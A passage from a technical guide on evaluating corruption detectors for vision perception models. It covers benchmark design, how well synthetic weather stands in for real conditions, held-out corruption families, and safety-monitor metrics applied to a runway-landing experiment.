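With the same number of images at each level, the pooled AUROC equals the average across levels because AUROC is itself an average over pairs of images. The pooled FPR95 differs from the average because it uses one threshold for the whole pool. The detector can miss 5% of all the fog images, and nearly all of those misses will be in the lightest fog, where they make up about 15% of the images. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch the other 85% of the lightest fog, which also produces false alarms on 64% of the clear images. The gap also shows that the paper defines FPR95 with a threshold that catches 95% of fog images. If the threshold instead let 95% of normal images pass, the pooled figure would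 equal the average.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that missing the light fog matters little because it hardly affects the network. This is a reasonable defence for a detector meant to catch harmful conditions, and it depends on the perception model's performance at each severity level. An evaluator could use that performance to set a minimum severity before looking at any detector scores.

Schmidt and colleagues instead chose the range of their white-pixel test based on the detector's performance. In this test, a white box covers part of the frame to imitate a sensor failure. They used 20 box sizes, from 0.7% to 11.9% of the image, and left out larger boxes because the detector caught them perfectly and smaller ones because they were "not reliably detected". Within this range, AUROC rose with box size, with a rank correlation of 0.997. They conclude that their method detects such failures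 and also ranks their severity.

Limiting the range makes sense for checking whether AUROC rises with severity. It doesn't support the broader claim that the method detects white-pixel failures, because the team removed the cases the method missed. Those cases also matter in practice, because a box covering less than 0.7% of the image could still hide a distant pedestrian. On a full-size Cityscapes frame, 0.7% is a square about 120 pixels wide. The paper doesn't test whether such boxes harm the segmentation, which would have been a better basis for keeping or excluding them.

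### Which images get which corruption

ImageNet-C applies every corruption at every severity to every image. With 19 corruptions and five severities, this turns the 5,000 COCO validation photos into 475,000 images. Alternatively, each photo can get a single corruption at a single severity, in rotation. This keeps the set at 5,000 images but leaves only about 53 for each of the 95 combinations. If a detector catches 80% of the images in one combination, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points, compared with ±1 when all 5,000 photos have that corruption at that severity.

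The full design also lets the evaluator compare severities on the same scenes. With one corruption per photo, severity 4 may look easier than severity 3 just because it was applied to simpler photos. The smaller design takes less computation and gives a quick overall figure, but it has too few images of each condition to support conclusions about any one condition.

Real conditions often combine several corruptions, such as darkness and motion blur, and the order in which the software applies them matters. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels and the blur averages each pixel over a 3×3 square. Applying noise and then blur leaves a standard deviation of about 3.3, while applying blur and then noise leaves the full 10. The order should match the path of the light and the data, starting with fog, followed by the effects of the lens, the sensor and the compression. Becker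 and colleagues recommend always reporting the order.

### Traces that give the corrupted copies away

Making a corrupted copy usually involves opening a file, possibly resizing it, altering it and saving it again. Each step can leave artifacts unrelated to fog or noise, and a detector may respond to them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares these files with images corrupted in memory without compression. With the strongest Gaussian noise, one classifier was right on 57% of the in-memory images and 10% of the released files, although people can hardly see the difference. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports "in memory" and "on disk" results separately.

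Resizing an image after corrupting it can weaken the corruption. For example, shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height can average each block of 16 pixels into one, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 20 to 5. To avoid such changes, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tests its 64×64 networks on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by corrupting images that were already small, rather than on shrunken ImageNet-C images.

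The remedy is to make a severity 0 copy of every clean image by running it through the whole process with the corruption switched off. These copies should then serve as the normal images instead of the original files. The evaluator can also test the detector on originals against severity 0 copies, where AUROC should be about 0.5. If it is 0.70, an AUROC of 0.72 on mild fog measured against the originals is almost no evidence that the detector responds to fog.

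To protect privacy, Aher blurred faces and number plates before adding the corruptions, so a clean clip and its corrupted copies have the same blurred patches. If the corruptions had been added first, the blurring software would probably have missed some faces in fog, leaving fewer blurred patches in the foggy copies.

### Many copies of few scenes

DRIVE-C has 76,800 corrupted frames, but they come from ten scenes, each about four seconds long. If a detector responds oddly to a bridge in one scene, it will probably do so in thousands of frames, so the frames aren't independent tests.

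A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per scene, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene. Every frame counts in full when ρ is 0, and each scene counts as a single frame when ρ is 1.

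For the whole of DRIVE-C, m is 7,680. With ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 7,679 × 0.1 = 768.9, and the effective sample size is about 100. The values of ρ below are illustrative assumptions.

| Test set | Frames | Scenes | n_eff if ρ = 0.1 | n_eff if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE-C, all corrupted frames | 76,800 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| DRIVE-C, fog at severity 3 | 1,280 | 10 | 93 | 20 |
| Kong and colleagues' nuScenes-C | 144,456 | 150 | 1,486 | 300 |

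The first two rows have almost the same n_eff, although one has 60 times as many frames. n_eff can't exceed the number of scenes divided by ρ, however many copies there are, so adding an eleventh scene to DRIVE-C would help, but adding a thirteenth corruption would make little difference. If a detector catches 90% of the corrupted frames, treating all 76,800 as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.2 percentage points, compared with about ±13 points for an effective sample size of 20.

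The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole scenes. The evaluator draws scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the copies of each one, recalculates the score, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the scores gives the margin of error, though even this is rough with only ten scenes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani resampled single images, but many of the SARD images are neighbouring video frames, so their margins of error on that dataset are probably too narrow.

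Dependence between images also matters when splitting the data. If a foggy copy of a scene is in the tuning set and a noisy copy is in the test set, the detector is tested on a street that was used to tune it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore kept near-duplicate SARD frames in the same split. Aher divided DRIVE-C by scene, but all three night scenes ended up in the test half, so a threshold chosen on the other half would be based only on daytime driving.

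### Checklist

1. Write down what counts as clean, following the ODD, and check a sample of the normal images by eye for rain, dirt and darkness.
2. List the hazards the vehicle may meet, by cause, and mark those that no corruption in the set covers.
3. Name the software, its version and the exact settings for every corruption.
4. For each severity, report a physical quantity where one exists, the measured distortion, and the perception model's performance.
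5. Confirm that each severity changes the image and that the damage increases from one level to the next.
6. Fix the range of severities before running any detector, and report every level separately.
7. Run the clean images through the same resizing and saving steps, then check that the detector can't tell them from the originals.
8. Check that the labels still fit the corrupted images.
9. Keep all copies of a scene in the same split, and give each split a similar mix of day, night and road types.
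10. State the number of scenes next to the number of images, and calculate margins of error by resampling scenes.
11. Save the random seeds, so that others can rebuild the same images.

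## Checking whether the corruptions stand for real, unknown conditions

A manufacturer that tests a detector on 15 software corruptions usually wants to conclude that the detector will also flag conditions that nobody listed. This assumes that results on synthetic conditions, such as software fog, also apply to the real versions, and that results on known conditions also apply to unknown ones. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, a detector may recognise real fog as easily as synthetic fog and still miss a lens fault that none of the engineers thought of.

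Most of the evidence comes from testing whether the perception models that perform best under synthetic corruption also perform best in real conditions. This is only indirect evidence about detectors, because a perception model should be unaffected by fog, while a corruption detector should flag it.

### An early warning from ordinary photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions in 2020. A classifier that does well on clean images tends to do well on every other test too, so raw accuracies would make even unrelated tests look related. To correct for this, they used 78 ordinary classifiers to fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on a changed test set from accuracy on the clean one. They then counted only what a classifier f achieves beyond the prediction:

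ρ(f) = accuracy_changed(f) − β(accuracy_clean(f))

If ordinary classifiers with 80% clean accuracy get 68% on the changed set, one that gets 71% has a ρ of 3 points.

The classifiers' ρ on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their ρ on ImageNetV2, the re-collected ImageNet test set. Their ρ on synthetic corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in their ρ on ImageNetV2.

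ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs gathered again by much the same method and has no particular connection with bad weather, so this result doesn't mean that synthetic fog is a poor substitute for real fog. The comparison tests whether resistance to noise, blur and fog carries over to a quite different kind of change, so it is better evidence about unknown conditions than about real weather. Taori and colleagues also limit their conclusion to averages over many corruptions. Some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted the results on re-collected data better than others.

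### Synthetic and real weather on the road

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tests segmentation models trained on Cityscapes under two conditions: the synthetic ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It then correlates the two sets of results to measure how far the models that did well on one test also did well on the other.

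| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy when the aim is to compare models. The other rows give less support for using them to predict performance in one particular condition. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, probably because benchmark fog, as described earlier, ignores distance. Becker and colleagues add that the appearance of physical fog also depends on scene layout and lighting. The brightness corruption is a poor substitute for night because it makes images lighter.

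The figure of 0.759 may also overstate how well the corruptions represent real weather. It is based on raw scores, without the correction that Taori and colleagues introduced, so a generally strong segmentation model would do better on both tests even if the corruptions had nothing to do with weather.

More physically realistic corruptions help with some conditions. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two learned systems that estimate a vehicle's path from its camera images. With simple image corruptions, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 settings. With corruptions that take depth and scene structure into account, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33. An engineer choosing between the two systems would therefore have picked a different one depending on which corruption software they used.

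They then compared combined corruptions with real drives:

| Synthetic condition | Better system and its lead | Real condition | Better system and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, 16.4 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, 2.3 m | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM, 5.2 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO, 10.9 m |

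The synthetic test identified the right system for two of the three conditions. This is weak evidence because each condition has only one real drive, on different roads from the synthetic one, and a winter morning differs from fog. The evening result is still a useful warning. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, automatic exposure, uneven lighting and camera noise in the dark.

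### The same comparison for detectors

Keser and colleagues tested detectors on both real and synthetic weather, and their synthetic results are a poor guide to which network to choose. The table compares the earlier figures for Grounding DINO with those for CLIP. Both detectors use a normalizing flow and accept 95% of normal images.

| Share of images missed | Grounding DINO, larger encoder | CLIP, large ResNet encoder |
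|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog, denser | 0% | 21% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |

An evaluator with only the synthetic images would choose Grounding DINO, but CLIP missed fewer of the real fog and rain images, although the difference in real fog is small enough to be chance. Keser and colleagues report miss rates for eight networks. The networks' rankings by miss rate have a correlation of 0.60 between the denser synthetic fog and real fog, but only 0.16 between synthetic and real rain. The low correlation for rain is probably due at least partly to the mismatch noted earlier between drops on the lens and a wet scene. Becker and colleagues' degradation-trained detector also did much worse on real weather than on synthetic corruption.

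Lens dirt is easier to study, because engineers can produce the real thing. For *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues applied dirt to camera lenses and had drivers take the cars out. They trained a network to find the soiled parts of an image and always tested it on real dirt. With 8,000 real images for training, its accuracy was 73.95%. Adding 8,000 images with computer-generated dirt raised it to 91.71%, but training on generated dirt alone reduced accuracy significantly. Uřičář and colleagues think the generated images don't capture the full variety of real dirt, even though their generator had learned from real examples. If they are right, generated dirt alone is probably not varied enough for testing either.

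Developers can partly check whether synthetic corruptions are realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, measured two statistics that distinguish real rain from clear weather and two that distinguish real snow. It then required every synthetic severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This rules out implausibly strong rain, but as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't establish that a model that copes with synthetic rain will also cope with real rain.

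### Real data can mislead too

Testing in real weather can also give misleading results. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar object-detection models on two datasets recorded in snow and sorted the frames by the number of laser returns from snowflakes. On both datasets, the models detected cars better as the snowfall got heavier.

When Yang and Bos removed the snowflakes with software, average precision on the snowier dataset rose at every level of snowfall, by 6.7% on average. Precision still increased with heavier snowfall, so the falling snow itself does not explain the trend. They attribute it to cars in the heavy-snow frames having more laser points on them. They suspect that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters the laser light in all directions, whereas bare paint reflects it away like a mirror, but they have not yet confirmed this.

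Simulations of snow usually model only the flakes in the air, and they show a steady decline in detection. The real results show the opposite trend, although both may be correct for what they measure. A detector that scored frames by snowflake count would have raised most of its alarms on the frames where these models did best.

Real foggy images also differ from clear ones in lighting, traffic and scenery. Researchers can't set the density of real fog, and they usually have no clear image of the same scene. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, was created to address these problems. It has about 660 scenes, each in a clear version and three densities of fog, with visibility of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. Generated images can show how performance changes as a condition gets stronger, while a set of real images often yields only a single figure for the condition, as *CNS-Bench*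 (2025) notes about a real-weather dataset.

Real test sets are often small, too. Foggy Driving has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a detector catches 90% of them, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, and it can be wider if some images show the same scene. Some real data is also recorded in artificial fog, including the 7,527 foggy lidar frames in *Fog-FWL* (2026). Artificial fog tests the sensor better than fog added by software because it is physically present, but it may differ from natural fog in droplet size or in how evenly it spreads.

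Some studies do not test on real conditions. Dario and colleagues excluded real footage from their runway test because their perception model was trained only on synthetic images, so the test used synthetic images with artificial corruptions.

### Corruptions unlike the ones in training

Even a perfect simulation of fog wouldn't show what happens in a condition that nobody simulated. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this problem in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using classifiers trained on altered images, a practice called data augmentation. Researchers normally exclude the test corruptions from training to keep the test fair, but Mintun and colleagues found that this isn't enough. Classifiers that had never trained on motion blur still improved on it if their training included slightly shifted copies of an image laid over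 each other, which look much like motion blur.

To measure such similarity, they describe each alteration t by the average change f(t) that it causes in a network's features. The distance between a set of training alterations A and a test corruption c is then the distance from c to its *nearest* training alteration:

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − mean f(c) ‖

The minimum distance matters because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. Across 512 training schemes, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

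They then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They chose strengths that made the new set about as hard as ImageNet-C for a classifier with ordinary training.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old set and new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
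| AugMix (mixtures of simple edits) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Training on a broad range of alterations seems to help more with unfamiliar ones than training on noise, which mostly helps with noise. Robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

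The degradation-trained detector described earlier had the same kind of advantage on familiar damage.

### When the test is already in the training data

Once a corruption is published, developers can train on it, tune thresholds with it, or choose among methods by their scores on it. A good score may then reflect only the system's earlier exposure to that corruption. This exposure can be unintentional, since the web images used to train models already contain many common corruptions.

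Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this has already happened to ImageNet-C. By searching LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images, they easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage like those in the benchmark. They responded with six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web:

- a mosaic that rebuilds the picture from small unrelated pictures of similar colour
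- glitches that shift strips of the image and its colour channels
- bent vertical lines that replace the whole picture
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers made of other image patches
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

The benchmark uses 273 photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, and car or truck. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each photograph gives 131,040 images. Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models on them, and 19 people sorted a sample of the images in 11,400 laboratory trials.

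Two kinds of numerical evidence suggest that LAION-C's images are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's. First, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images in a network's feature space, LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION collection, while ImageNet-C is about 40. Second, models do much worse on LAION-C. This is less convincing, because images can be hard without being unfamiliar, and the LAION-C team set the strongest corruption level so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than guessing.

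The best models matched or beat the best human participants on these distortions. This suggests that web-trained models can cope with corruptions they have not already seen.

A public test can quickly lose its value once models are trained on its distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues took a large model that averaged 57.2% accuracy over the six distortions and trained it further on other photographs with the same distortions. Its average rose to 87.7%, and its accuracy on stickers, the hardest distortion, rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy on undistorted photographs barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The team ran this experiment to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they ask others not to use the benchmark for training. The retrained model might be no better than before on the next unfamiliar distortion.

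LAION-C is of limited use for testing a detector on a car. One of its corruptions turns the image into a mosaic of small pictures, which would not happen to a car's camera and is probably easier to flag than thin haze. As with LAION-C, though, the evaluator needs some corruptions that the developers have not used, whatever their source.

### Holding out whole families

The remedy, as suggested earlier for the degradation-trained detector, is to withhold a whole family of corruptions from the developers. Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions are suitable for tuning but not for testing on unknown conditions, because they resemble the main 15, as Mintun and colleagues point out. Speckle noise, for example, is close to Gaussian noise.

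A corruption's name or assigned family doesn't reliably show which other corruptions affect models in the same way. Mintun and colleagues found that "glass blur" behaves more like noise, probably because it swaps neighbouring pixels at random. In the *CrowdCC* tests, lens flare and haze belong to different families, but the models' losses under the two had a correlation of 0.944, so lens flare isn't really held out if the training data includes haze.

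Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, grouped corruptions by their effects instead. They trained a separate network on each of 40 corruptions and grouped two corruptions together if training on either one helped against much the same other corruptions. This gave six families, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and fine-grained artefacts. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 other classifiers lost under each corruption. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same family and 0.10 for corruptions in different families.

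Covering more corruption families also made a benchmark better at predicting results on natural images. The average correlation with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, was 0.70 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two families and 0.76 for those with one corruption from each of the six families. These correlations use raw losses of accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found after correcting for clean accuracy.

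For a detector, the procedure is as follows:

1. Group the corruptions by how the detector or the perception model responds to them, and merge any families that turn out to be closely related.
2. Leave one family out of everything: training, tuning, the choice of threshold and the choice between competing methods.
3. Test on that family, then repeat the whole process with each of the other families left out in turn.
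4. Report every held-out result, with the worst family next to the average.
5. Record real bad weather and real lens damage, together with clear images from the same camera and roads, and don't touch these recordings until the design is final.
6. If the results lead to a change in the design, treat the recordings as tuning data from then on and make new ones for the next test.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a detector learns from 20 corruptions in five families, and its threshold gives false alarms on 5% of clear frames.

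| Family | Number of corruptions | Caught when the family was in training | Caught when the family was held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 98% | 91% |
| Blur | 5 | 96% | 85% |
| Weather | 5 | 92% | 68% |
| Compression | 4 | 95% | 88% |
| Lens obstruction | 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Average over the 20 corruptions | | 95.0% | 79.6% |

When the detector has never seen an obstructed lens, it misses 800 of every 1,000 such frames. The usual report would give a figure of 95%. The failure isn't apparent from the held-out average of 79.6% either, because lens obstruction is only one of 20 corruptions. Giving each family equal weight lowers that average to 70.4%, but the problem still isn't apparent.

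The manufacturer can add obstruction to the training data and raise that row's score to 90%. This is worth doing because mud on a lens is a real hazard, but it doesn't make the detector better at catching faults that nobody listed. The original 20% is still the best available indication of how badly the detector could do on such a fault.

Some evidence supports reporting the worst result. For the segmentation models in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the worst score over the 15 corruptions correlated slightly more strongly with performance in real conditions than the average score did.

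Good results on held-out families support only a weak conclusion because there are so few families. If a detector passes on all five held-out families, and unlisted conditions are random draws from the same pool, the detector could still fail on up to 45% of unlisted conditions (1 − 0.05^(1/5)) at the usual 95% confidence level. If it passes on all of 12 families, the limit falls to 22%. The random-draw assumption is also optimistic, since unlisted conditions are likely to be stranger than listed ones.

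### In defence of synthetic tests

An evaluator can repeat a synthetic test exactly, change one factor at a time and keep the traffic the same. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three object-detection models on the same 7,481 KITTI images under 4,201 combinations of fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. It required an F1 score of at least 0.65 for detecting vehicles. YOLO11s scored highest in clear conditions, with 0.782, but in medium fog with the strongest darkening it was the only model to fall below this threshold, with 0.643 against 0.663 and 0.667 for the others.

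The limits were also specific to each model. When Li, Cao and colleagues used one model's limits to predict whether another would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used each model's own limits. Real drives could not have isolated this, because the same cars are never in the same places under thousands of different weather conditions. However, the researchers edited in all the weather, so the exact limits may not hold on a real road.

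Taori and colleagues make a similar defence after their negative result. They didn't want their paper to discourage research on synthetic corruptions, which they consider interesting whether or not the results predict anything about natural images.

Synthetic tests are most useful for finding failures. If a detector raises no alarm when software fog hides half the road, the engineers have a concrete fault to investigate before anyone has driven in fog. A pass is much less informative, because the detector may have reacted to something that real fog lacks. Failures also need checking. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that physics-based simulators often rely on simplifying assumptions, and in the snow study by Yang and Bos the real trend ran the opposite way. A few real recordings of the condition are usually enough to show whether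 a synthetic failure also happens on the road, and collecting them takes far less work than searching for every possible failure in real weather.

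## Scoring the detector against the perception model's errors

The evaluator runs the perception model and the detector on each test image. The model's output is right or wrong, and the detector accepts or rejects it, so every image falls into one of four groups. The sizes of these groups show how much safety the detector adds and how many correct outputs it discards.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

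Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this comparison. In the simplest version, each is a share of all n test images:

safety gain = (wrong outputs with an alarm) / n

residual hazard = (wrong outputs without an alarm) / n

availability cost = (correct outputs with an alarm) / n

Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and the detector flags 120 of those and 80 of the other 800. The safety gain is 0.12, from the 120 errors flagged. The residual hazard is 0.08, from the 80 errors missed, and the availability cost is 0.08, from the 80 correct images flagged. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, and safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images rejected. Both sums are 0.20 here.

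The detector catches 120/200 = 60% of the errors and rejects 80/800 = 10% of the correct outputs. A detector that raised alarms at random would flag the same percentage of both, so the gap between the two rates shows whether alarms are more likely on errors than on correct outputs. Safety gain alone does not show this, because it can also be high when the detector rejects nearly everything.

### The runway experiment

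Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test detectors for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway as it lands. The perception model was YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection model, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. An image counted as a model error if the model missed the runway or predicted a box whose overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) was below 0.7.

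They compared three kinds of detector:

- A position check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits in the ODD, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- An image-statistics detector measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- An internals-based detector works like Outside-the-Box, with boxes drawn around the model's last-layer features for correct training detections.

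On the ordinary test images, which Dario and colleagues call the nominal set, the model was wrong on 20.2% of images. (They also report that it found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies at least 21.9% wrong images, so the two figures probably come from slightly different settings.)

| Nominal set | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
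|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model internals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three in series | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The first two detectors are barely better than random alarms at finding errors, and only the internals-based detector clearly separates wrong outputs from correct ones.

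Dario and colleagues note that the combination's safety gain of 0.097 is close to the sum of the individual gains, and conclude that the detectors complement each other. The gain is weak evidence for that conclusion. Three detectors with the same catch rates would reach about 0.102 if they raised alarms independently. The combination also rejects 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would give a safety gain of 0.082. Dario and colleagues consider the availability of such systems too low for safety-critical use.

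### The same detectors on corrupted images

They then applied five of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to all 2,212 images at three severities. They left the position check out of this test because corrupting an image doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. Each cell for a detector gives safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost.

| Corruption and severity | Model errors | Image statistics | Model internals |
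|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.043 / 0.572 | 0.066 / 0.215 / 0.085 |
| Brightness, medium | 0.451 | 0.446 / 0.005 / 0.537 | 0.128 / 0.323 / 0.090 |
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur, mild | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.173 / 0.267 | 0.055 / 0.192 / 0.082 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 / 0.000 / 0.579 | 0.094 / 0.327 / 0.116 |
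| Defocus blur, strong | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.000 / 0.384 | 0.130 / 0.486 / 0.154 |
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 / 0.062 / 0.587 | 0.057 / 0.204 / 0.086 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, mild | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.220 / 0.144 | 0.049 / 0.223 / 0.092 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
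| Frosted blur, strong | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.124 / 0.433 | 0.083 / 0.324 / 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.600 | 0.600 / 0.000 / 0.400 | 0.037 / 0.563 / 0.146 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

Under mild Gaussian noise, the image-statistics detector leaves no residual hazard, but it rejects 99.8% of all images (31.9% that the model got wrong and 67.9% that it got right). It is therefore about as useful as a detector that rejects every image.

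Medium frosted blur, by contrast, raises the model's error rate from 0.202 to 0.386 but barely changes how often the detector flags images. The detector flags 0.060 + 0.134 = 0.194 of the blurred images, compared with 0.191 of the nominal set. The likely reason is that frosted blur mostly swaps neighbouring pixels, which hardly changes an image's overall brightness, saturation or entropy.

A score for telling clean images from corrupted ones would be very different in these two cases. For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, AUROC is ½ · (1 + share of abnormal inputs flagged − share of normal inputs flagged).

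| Image-statistics detector | Mild Gaussian noise | Medium frosted blur |
|---|---|---|
| Share of corrupted images flagged | 0.998 | 0.194 |
| Share of nominal images flagged | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| AUROC, corrupted against nominal images | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of model errors caught | 100% | 16% |
| Share of correct outputs rejected | 99.7% | 22% |
| AUROC, model errors against correct outputs | 0.50 | 0.47 |

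The detector gets a good corruption score on the noisy images, but its model-error score shows that its alarms don't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. It fails on both scores for the blurred images, but only the model-error evaluation shows that this failure matters, because the blur makes the model wrong on nearly two images in five.

The detector does better when a test mixes conditions. If half the images are nominal and half have strong noise, it catches 84% of the errors and rejects 34% of the correct outputs. With mild noise instead, it catches 69% of the errors and rejects 56% of the correct outputs. The detector recognises some bad conditions, which is useful if the model fails on most images in those conditions. Otherwise, it rejects many correct outputs.

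Strong fog is harder to judge. The model is still right on 70.7% of the images, and the detector rejects nearly all of them. However, the ODD for this system requires clear daylight without fog, so an evaluator scoring against the ODD would count these alarms as correct. Dario and colleagues also defend the large loss of availability by arguing that such corruptions are rare in practice. That argument doesn't apply to the correct outputs that the detector rejects on the nominal set, which amount to 15% of all images.

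### How the internals-based detector changes places

On the nominal set, the internals-based detector offers the best trade-off of the three. On the corrupted images, its safety gain is lower than the image-statistics detector's in 14 of the 15 sets and nearly equal in the other, medium frosted blur. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should filter out corrupted images first and use the internals-based detector on the rest.

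Much of this reversal comes from the number of alarms. The image-statistics detector flags wrong outputs at most about five percentage points more often than correct ones in all 15 sets. The internals-based detector raises far fewer alarms and still flags wrong outputs more often than correct ones in ten of the sets, though it flags them less often in the other five.

| Internals-based detector | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
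|---|---|---|
| Nominal set | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Strong fog | 27.3% | 12.7% |
| Strong defocus blur | 21.1% | 40.1% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 6.2% | 36.5% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 5.8% | 46.2% |

A likely explanation is that the detector examines the features of the boxes the model predicts. If noise makes the model miss the runway entirely, the detector may have no box to examine and so raise no alarm. When the model finds the runway, the noise has still changed the features, so the detector raises an alarm on a correct output. An average over all 15 sets would hide both the good result in fog and the reversal in noise.

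### Risk–coverage curves

The three measures describe a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors before choosing a threshold, researchers often use a risk–coverage curve. They sort the images from least to most abnormal and accept them one at a time. Coverage is the share of images accepted so far. Selective risk is the share of the accepted images that the model gets wrong.

The area under this curve is called AURC, and lower is better. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, it is the average selective risk over equally spaced coverages:

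AURC = (1/n) · Σ_k (errors among the k least abnormal images) / k

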